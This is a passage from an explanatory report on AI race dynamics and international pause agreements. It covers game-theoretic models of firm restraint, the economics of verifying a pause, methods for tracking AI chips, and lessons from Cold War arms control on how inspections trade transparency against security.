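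With several companies, one company's restraint may not spread. In Gan's model of three companies, if one adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. The companies in his model each choose a fixed share of compute for research, so they can't threaten to speed up again if the others do. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. But a company under pressure from investors may struggle to make that commitment convincing.

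The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers know and agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that one firm thinks the hazard is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.3. The second believes racing is worth 0.43 and pacing 0.40, so it races, and the first races in response. Voluntary restraint therefore depends on the least worried firm. The firms must also agree on where the safety threshold is, and nobody knows how to measure that for AI.

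A firm that doesn't know the danger may slow down to learn from its rival's experiments rather than to cooperate. Choi and colleagues include this motive in their model, and also find that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more closely correlated. This would apply to AI companies that build similar systems in similar ways.

Restraint also depends on whether the danger comes from building more capable systems or from having them. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that it comes only from building them. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger persists after everyone has stopped, a firm stops only when further progress would make the danger grow fast enough. A severe but constant danger doesn't stop anyone, and a higher level of danger prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to perish anyway have less to protect. Under that rule, the two firms that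 stopped after 3.5 units in the earlier example would never stop. Gan's baseline attributes half of the hazard to each source, but he assumed that split and didn't measure it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. Real companies choose how much to spend on safety research, and since it can protect rivals too, each has a reason to leave some of the work to others. In Gan's model, companies' safety research lowers the hazard of every later system. A year of research using 5 percent of compute cuts that hazard by nearly two-thirds. Quadrupling that share makes the research only one and a half times as fast, partly because half of the learning needs no compute of its own. Delay is worthwhile in his model because it gives companies time for this research. If danger comes only from having AI systems, and nobody learns about safety, a slower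 race just exposes everyone for longer.

The firms also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society too. With their numbers, the lower cutoff of 0.5 equals 0.2 divided by 0.40, the value that a firm loses in a disaster. If each firm also counted harm to others worth nine times its own value, and that harm grew along with its profits, the cutoff would fall to 0.2/4 = 0.05. With a decade as the unit of time, firms would then hold back once the risk of disaster reached 0.5 percent a year, instead of racing until it reached 5 percent.

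Profit-seeking firms also do not always cooperate to remove the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in the middle region, sufficiently patient firms can earn more by taking turns pushing ahead of the safety threshold than by pacing. Both firms would prefer this to staying safe, while everyone else would share the danger and receive none of the profits.

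## Verification: detecting a breach in time to answer it

Governments that sign a pause face the same problem as Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which have no treaty. Each needs to learn that the other has sped up while there is still time to respond. Verification is how the parties check on each other. In 1989, American officials preparing for START, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a breach matters, and answering in time. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same division to AI.

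Collecting information to verify limits on AI mostly means finding chips and learning what they are being used for. Whether a breach matters depends largely on its size, since a dozen hidden chips probably won't change the balance between two countries but a hundred thousand might. If China secretly broke a pause, the United States could restart its own programme, but this would protect its position only if it acted within the response window, which is the time left before China catches up.

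### The price of deterrence

An inspection game models one party that may break a rule and another that checks for violations. In Gan's version, each country plays both parts. The two countries first decide whether to join a pause and pay for monitoring. Each then complies or secretly advances. If one advances, inspectors detect it at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country chooses whether to restart.

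The payoffs are those of the running example: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 for a breakout, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A country that discovers a breach will restart, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. A breakout is therefore a gamble that pays 3.2 if nobody finds it within the response window and 1.0 if somebody does. Complying is at least as good when

(chance of escaping detection) × 3.2 + (chance of detection) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

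This holds if a breakout has at most a 68 percent chance (1.5/2.2) of escaping timely detection, so inspectors need to catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time.

If inspectors average m findings a month, the chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so inspectors must average at least 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

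Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed doesn't exceed this limit:

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556.

The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than the example assumes, would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, inspectors would need 0.19 findings a month, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either side. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for, a breakout at the start would succeed 51 percent of the time, so the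 agreement depends on neither country wanting to try one.

What monitoring can achieve also depends on which game the countries are playing. In the stag hunt version of the example, an undetected breakout is worth 2.2 and complying is worth 2.5, so inspections are useful only as reassurance. In the chicken version, a country that discovered a breach would get 0.1 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it would wait. Its rival can predict this, so no amount of monitoring will deter the rival from a breach.

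### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, the two countries' AI systems don't improve, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore needs to make the same amount of progress but can make it faster.

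The window begins at 12 months even though the follower is only six months behind. In this scenario, at first about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less left to absorb as it gets closer.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
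| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A joint race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. Anyone comparing the two countries' AI systems would see the same gap as on the day they signed.

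Gan recalculates that date under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of the control, not half | 10.8 |
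| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

(The proposed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8 it would end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies.)

Agreements are hardest to sustain between near-equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and these two countries could at least begin an agreement. If they are also level in capability, a cheater is ahead from its first day. No agreement can then hold if six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but if it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

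Policies that slow the follower therefore make an agreement easier to verify. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Plan A would help a follower catch up by having companies publish their methods, but it would also give each side a kill switch for the other's new chips, so a cheater could not count on being able to use its new chips.

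Matched safety research also makes the pause itself safer, if both countries commit to the same safety work and inspectors check that they do it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. In the running example, this lowers the risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and more to spend on inspectors. The agreement lasts longer than in the baseline if checking the safety work adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

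### How far to trust the dates

The dates come from a preprint by one economist, Gan. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and Gan says he checked its output. Because his payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative, the dates are useful for comparing policies but don't predict how long a treaty would last. The costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates. In every variation he tries that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years of growing compute.

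The dates would change a great deal under the risk level in his own simulation, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold from that point until month 10.4. For the first six months, something other than the fear of detection would have to keep the two countries from cheating.

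Gan also treats being overtaken as defeat. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower has no more of the leader's progress to absorb once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. In a breakout like this, the follower wins only if it can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

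Affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee that the pause will hold. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, so a race remains an equilibrium even after both have signed the agreement and paid for monitoring.

The most important assumption for negotiators is that the cheater can run its whole national programme in secret. If inspectors know where most of the chips are, the cheater can secretly use only the rest. Adapting a formula in Gan's appendix gives estimates for a follower that is six months behind, absorbs nothing from the leader and has a hidden stock of chips that can't grow. Catching up takes about 23 months if that stock equals 5 percent of the leader's compute at signing, and about 41 months if it equals 1.5 percent, the share of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. The window also stops shrinking, because the hidden stock stays the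 same size.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and checking that declared chips stay within the rules. They consider new chips the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

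Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Plan A assumes that inspectors with access to sales records would do much better, reaching 98.5 percent. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, although it was not meant to include smaller sites.

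A hidden data centre is detectable mainly by its cooling equipment and electricity use. The usual unit for a data centre's size is the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
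| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government that tried to hide a site would be harder to catch, and they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

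The difficulty of spotting small data centres from above is a serious problem for the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A thousand H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach the training limit in a month, and a data centre of that size looks from above like part of a hospital.

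The search for hidden chips matters most when a country joins, because tracking new chips does nothing about those already sold. After it joins, good tracking should keep the hidden stock from growing, but better algorithms would still let cheaters do more with the chips they had.

### Checking what the chips do

If every declared chip sits in a monitored data centre, the easiest thing to verify is that the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. It is much harder to verify that a running data centre is serving customers and not training a new model. A full halt is therefore easier to check than Plan A or Kokotajlo's cap, both of which allow some training.

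Cloud companies already keep records that can help reveal a breach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that calculate each customer's total computing from the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed used, and the length of use. Because a customer could split a large job among several providers, the providers would need to share their figures. These audits depend on honest records, so they are better suited to catching a private customer than a government that owns the data centre.

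*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 verification methods by how close they are to use. Physical inspections, billing records and rough power monitoring are ready now. Programs that recognise AI training from a data centre's activity are also ready, if the operator cooperates. Some have been right 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. The methods that a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are among the least developed.

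One way a developer can prove how it trained a model is to let inspectors repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors pick a stretch of training between two copies, rerun it on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same result. Researchers haven't yet produced a version that is both secure and efficient.

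Other researchers are trying to check workloads from outside the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector whose only evidence is a trusted electricity meter. The operator controls the workload, the number format, the clock speed and what the machine does when idle, so the same reading could come from different amounts of computing. The meter also can't confirm that the declared work took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer signal, the current flowing into the chip. Its measurements come from a single Nvidia H200, a far simpler setting than a data centre with thousands of chips and an operator determined to cheat.

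### Chips that vouch for themselves

Hardware-enabled guarantees would build verification into the computing hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which a small extra processor monitors the AI chip and produces records that outsiders can check. The processor could also block work that breaks the rules. A sealed enclosure protects the processor and disables it if anyone tries to get in.

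Each country would have to trust a device that its rival might have designed or built. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each could supply its own processor and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. Random tests would guard against tampering at the factory. If inspectors take apart one device in a thousand, and a thousand devices are compromised, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. If only ten are compromised, the chance falls to 1 percent, and Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

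Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop built-in meters, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work began in 2026, it would finish between about 2032 and 2034, well after the 2029 signing in Plan A.

Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tracking through the chips' existing software only as a supplement, because such tracking has limitations.

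### People and small experiments

For an agreement in the next few years, most of the evidence would have to come from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues this, and favours whistleblowers and interviews, which states have used before and which need no new technology. Inspectors could also install cameras and compare a data centre with its building plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the plans to look for hidden rooms full of chips, an idea it takes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on the designs of nuclear plants.

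People matter even more if the agreement also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. This supports the commenter who objected that Plan A's limits on data centres would do little against efficient new methods. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips.

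Scher lists 28 ways to check on research. A government could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could interview researchers, work permanently inside AI companies, or use AI that reads code and reports only signs of forbidden work. International judges could approve searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to demand inspections, but no member has ever used it.

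Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for inspectors to focus on. Inspectors will lose this advantage as AI systems take over more of the research. A government can copy an AI researcher onto hidden chips, and the copy won't report a secret project to a foreign embassy unless someone has trained it to.

Decentralised training could also weaken checks on hardware. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. These models are far smaller than the most capable ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks on specialised AI chips would no longer be enough if violators could train frontier models this way on thousands of consumer devices.

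Governments have done much less on verification than researchers have. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines past cooperation between the two countries for ways to verify AI commitments.

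### False alarms and penalties

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would sometimes be wrong, so a government might abandon a pause that its rival was keeping. If the chance of this is 10 percent, the pause is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, which makes cheating relatively more attractive and leaves less to spend on monitoring. The critical window rises to 9.8 months, and the agreement in the running example can last only until about month 8. If the chance of a mistaken collapse is above about 16 percent, the agreement can't hold even at the start.

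Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, but even a low rate of false alarms could be a burden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have to visit at least 100 innocent sites.

Governments could respond to a finding with a penalty, such as a loss of trade, and keep the pause in place. A larger penalty deters more cheating, but it also makes joining riskier for a country that means to comply. Suppose inspectors catch 40 percent of breakouts, wrongly accuse a compliant country 10 percent of the time, and cost each side 0.86, as at the start of Gan's pause. Suppose also that a cheater keeps what it has gained. Complying is better than cheating if

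2.5 − 0.1 × penalty > 3.2 − 0.4 × penalty,

so the penalty must be above 2.3. But a country will join only if the pause is still worth more than the race after it has paid for monitoring and allowed for false accusations, which requires a penalty below 6.4.

If the rate of false accusations doubles to 20 percent, the penalty has to be above 3.5 to deter cheating and below 3.2 to attract members, so no penalty works. Catching 60 percent of breakouts instead of 40 would lower the minimum penalty to 1.75 and make an agreement possible again. Better inspectors help to deter cheating and attract members, while a harsher penalty deters cheating but makes joining less attractive.

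Confirming an alarm before acting on it, for instance by sending a team to the suspected site, guards against false alarms but uses up part of the time available to respond. In Gan's example, a one-month delay before restarting shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

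## What inspection reveals, and why arms control is rare

A team that visits a suspected data centre to check an alarm may also see how the hosts train their models and which of their armed forces use them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of what inspectors will see is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of everything it produced. Two rivals that kept the same balance of power with fewer weapons would both save money, so it is puzzling that they rarely agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat, insufficient because a state can prove it is complying by letting its rival look wherever it wants. But the rival would then also see the state's weaknesses, a problem they call the transparency-security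 trade-off.

### What a deal requires

In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers terms for settling their disputes. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. Refusing the offer also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can still invest in a secret weapon. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, but too late to stop it. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors.

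A deal has to satisfy two conditions. First, B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k/δ.

S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict, which A can offer B as a reward for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under A's punishment, and δ is the weight each state gives to the next period compared with this one.

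Second, A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal:

W + X ≤ T.

W is what A would get from a conflict after inspecting B. X is what B would get by expelling the monitors and arming. T is the value of everything in dispute if nobody fights or arms.

A hypothetical example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose T is 10 and δ is 0.9. A conflict today would give A 5 and B 3 and destroy the other 2, but B would get 7 if it had the weapon. An attempt to build the weapon costs 0.1 and has a 30 percent chance of success. If monitors learn only whether B is arming, S is 2 and G is 4. The first condition then holds when A would detect at least 35 percent of failed attempts. X is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.11 = 4.09, so W can be at most 5.91. Inspections can therefore raise what A would get from a conflict by at most 0.91.

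Now suppose A's spies would detect 10 percent of attempts without B's help. Monitors can raise that figure, but with every ten percentage points they add, they also reveal secrets that shift some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

| Value shifted per ten points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | 100% | Yes |
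| 0.1 | 42% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% | Barely |
| 0.3 | 80% | 40% | No |

The values in the second column rise because A could now do better in a conflict, so it has to keep more for itself and can offer B less.

Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if inspections leak nothing, however quickly B could arm and however decisive the weapon would be. But Gan found that a short response window can rule out a pause. The results differ because Gan assumes monitoring is expensive, while Coe and Vaynman treat its cost as negligible and assume that enough access makes detection certain. Hidden data centres are a problem for this last assumption, unless monitors may search the whole country.

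Leaks would also make Gan's pause harder to keep. Suppose both countries accept the same inspections, and the follower learns enough from each 0.01 findings a month to shorten the 12-month window by half a month. Deterrence at the start then requires about 0.038 findings a month instead of 0.032. If the window shrinks by more than about 0.92 months for each 0.01 findings a month, no amount of monitoring the countries would pay for is enough.

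### Iraq, battleships and satellites

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races, including Iraq's. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office. That office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

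Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dock. They never limited armies or air forces, which a state could expand quickly by drafting conscripts and using civilian aircraft factories. Inspectors could have checked the size of these forces, but Britain refused to admit them because they would have revealed how little war material it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

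The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, when only inspectors could have verified it. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos, and in 1972 the two countries signed SALT I. It limited launchers because satellites couldn't reliably see the missiles themselves.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that one also has to explain why adversaries negotiate at all. A government that doesn't want a deal can always say that the inspections are too intrusive.

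### Four attempts at control

| Agreement | What inspectors could examine | What this could expose | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium mines and nuclear plants everywhere | The closed Soviet economy and the Soviet bomb project | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing | Nothing | A vast secret Soviet programme |
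| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases and the exit of a Soviet missile factory | Details of missiles that the treaty allowed | Both sides destroyed their intermediate-range missiles |
| START, 1991 | Missile bases, and the number of warheads on a missile | Missile loads and flight-test data | Large cuts and a successor treaty |

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, is weaker evidence for the trade-off than it looks. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That gave Stalin a reason to refuse even if the inspectors could have seen nothing but uranium.

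The INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, is the best evidence that changing the method of inspection can make a deal possible. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Then officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and the CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers built a sensor for the factory exit that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving. Coe and Vaynman report in their online appendix that both governments accepted this method although they knew it could miss some violations.

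But the Soviet leadership had changed too. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would see how weak and disorganised they were. The politicians outvoted him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. The sensor alone might not have been enough under a leader who trusted his generals more.

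START, which limited long-range weapons, similarly let inspectors count the warheads on a missile but allowed the host to cover them first. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the United States and Russia extended the successor treaty, New START, for five years in 2021 without conditions.

Biological weapons show how strong the fear of disclosure can be. In 1991, after learning about the Soviet programme, the United States still opposed stronger inspections, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence. Disputes over trade secrets and export controls also helped defeat later proposals, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The technology made those disputes worse, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the building around it can be full of unrelated commercial secrets.

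### What inspectors of AI would learn

Daley writes that inspectors trying to confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces.

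Some of these secrets matter more than others:

- Model weights are the most dangerous to lose. An inspector who photographs a missile doesn't have a missile, but one who copies the weights has the model.
- Algorithms and training methods would help a follower catch up, which shortens the response window for both sides.
- The locations of large data centres are hard to hide anyway, but an official list would help a rival choose targets. American analysts in 1963 thought that the Soviet Union feared inspections for this reason.
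- Military uses could reveal how a country plans to fight, even if inspectors came only to check the size of a training run.

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, writing in Perry World House's collection, conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and share the same systems, so inspectors would need to see algorithms, data and deployment plans. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe would therefore give up on controlling AI itself and have leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks.

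The argument that inspection reveals too much is strongest against rules on what AI may do, and weaker against limits on how much computing power goes into training. An inspector who only has to measure computing power doesn't need to know whether the model will fly drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors see less by accident.

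Chatham House, a London think tank, says that China "cannot accept" rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many models, so this claim can only apply to the models and methods they keep private. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing in an American policy journal, claim that China strongly favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Both claims could be true if China wants agreements without inspectors, but they are outside analysts' opinions, not Chinese policy statements.

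Official support for inspections may also be insincere. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected to offering access to all government sites under a chemical weapons treaty, because the United States could not accept such a rule itself. A government's willingness to open its own laboratories is therefore better evidence of its position than its enthusiasm for inspecting another country's. The United States might be as reluctant as China to open its laboratories, since the leader has more technical secrets worth stealing.

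### Answers of yes or no

The ideal inspection would reveal whether a country is complying and nothing else. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could see everything and report only that. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

Zero-knowledge proofs might replace the neutral party. They use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, so a data centre could prove that a run stayed below the limit and keep its methods secret. Daley accepts that such a proof can bound what a single report reveals, but he warns that a rival could infer more from a series of them. The series might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if the rival also has satellite images and records of electricity use. The rival can also store the reports and study them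 later with better AI.

A yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the question. An inspector who can ask whether a run used more than any chosen amount of computing can find the exact amount among 1,024 possible values with ten questions. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance and limiting how often inspectors may ask.

Inspectors would still have to search buildings to find undeclared chips, and those searches would expose whatever else is inside. Yes-or-no checks would therefore ease the trade-off most at sites both sides already know about.

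Cryptography also can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but their science couldn't establish that seven inspections were enough and three too few. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

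Daley expects AI negotiators to face the same problem: fear of spying limits what inspectors may see, opponents at home use the remaining doubt to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, and think limits on superintelligence could succeed without the best possible balance between transparency and security. This is more plausible if the race is a stag hunt than if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where inspections also have to deter cheating.

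### How far the analogy goes

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds several similarities between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. In both cases, inspectors have to check companies as well as governments, count items that have peaceful uses, and protect secrets from capable spies. The paper also warns that states may be less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they give its dangers a lower priority, though that priority could change.

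Private ownership makes inspection safer in some ways and riskier in others. Inspections are safer at civilian sites with no military work, and in countries where the press already reports much of what inspectors would find, so American companies should be easier to inspect than Soviet weapons factories were. But a frontier company's trade secrets may be what gives its country the lead, and the company also has to keep them from domestic competitors.

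Because AI is dual-use, a broad ban may be easier to check than a narrow one. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. This would have slowed any attempt to build a mechanised army and made violations easy to see, but at enormous cost to their economies. Similarly, a halt to all large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on military runs alone. It would also carry an economic cost, though companies could still sell the models they had.

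Large training runs make AI more like battleships than biological weapons, because a rival can watch the biggest sites from space. The United States and China could follow the naval treaties and SALT I by starting with limits on what each can already see the other doing, such as building very large data centres, without admitting inspectors. Such a limit might shift competition towards better algorithms, much as the naval treaties left the powers free to compete in aircraft.

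AI differs from earlier weapons most in how fast it changes. A battleship's guns stayed about as dangerous from one year to the next, but a fixed amount of computing power produces more capable AI as methods improve. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer questions, with no new training run for anyone to detect. Negotiators would have to keep revising the limits, and each revision could reopen the argument about access. Scientists spent two decades developing the checks for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley thinks American and Chinese experts should begin joint tests of verification methods before their governments agree on anything, and measure what each method detects and what information it leaks.

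## Bargaining between a leader and a follower

Even if two governments trusted each other's inspectors, they would still have to agree on the terms of a pause. The leader would give up a chance to widen its lead, and the follower would give up a chance to catch up. In Gan's example with control shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a joint race is worth 1.24 to the leader and 0.76 to the follower, while a joint pause is worth 2.86 and 2.14 before monitoring costs, a combined gain of 3.0. The leader could give the follower up to 1.62 of that gain, or the follower could give the leader up to 1.38, without either doing worse than in a race.

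Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He says rational states might still miss it because they may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

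### Strength that nobody can prove

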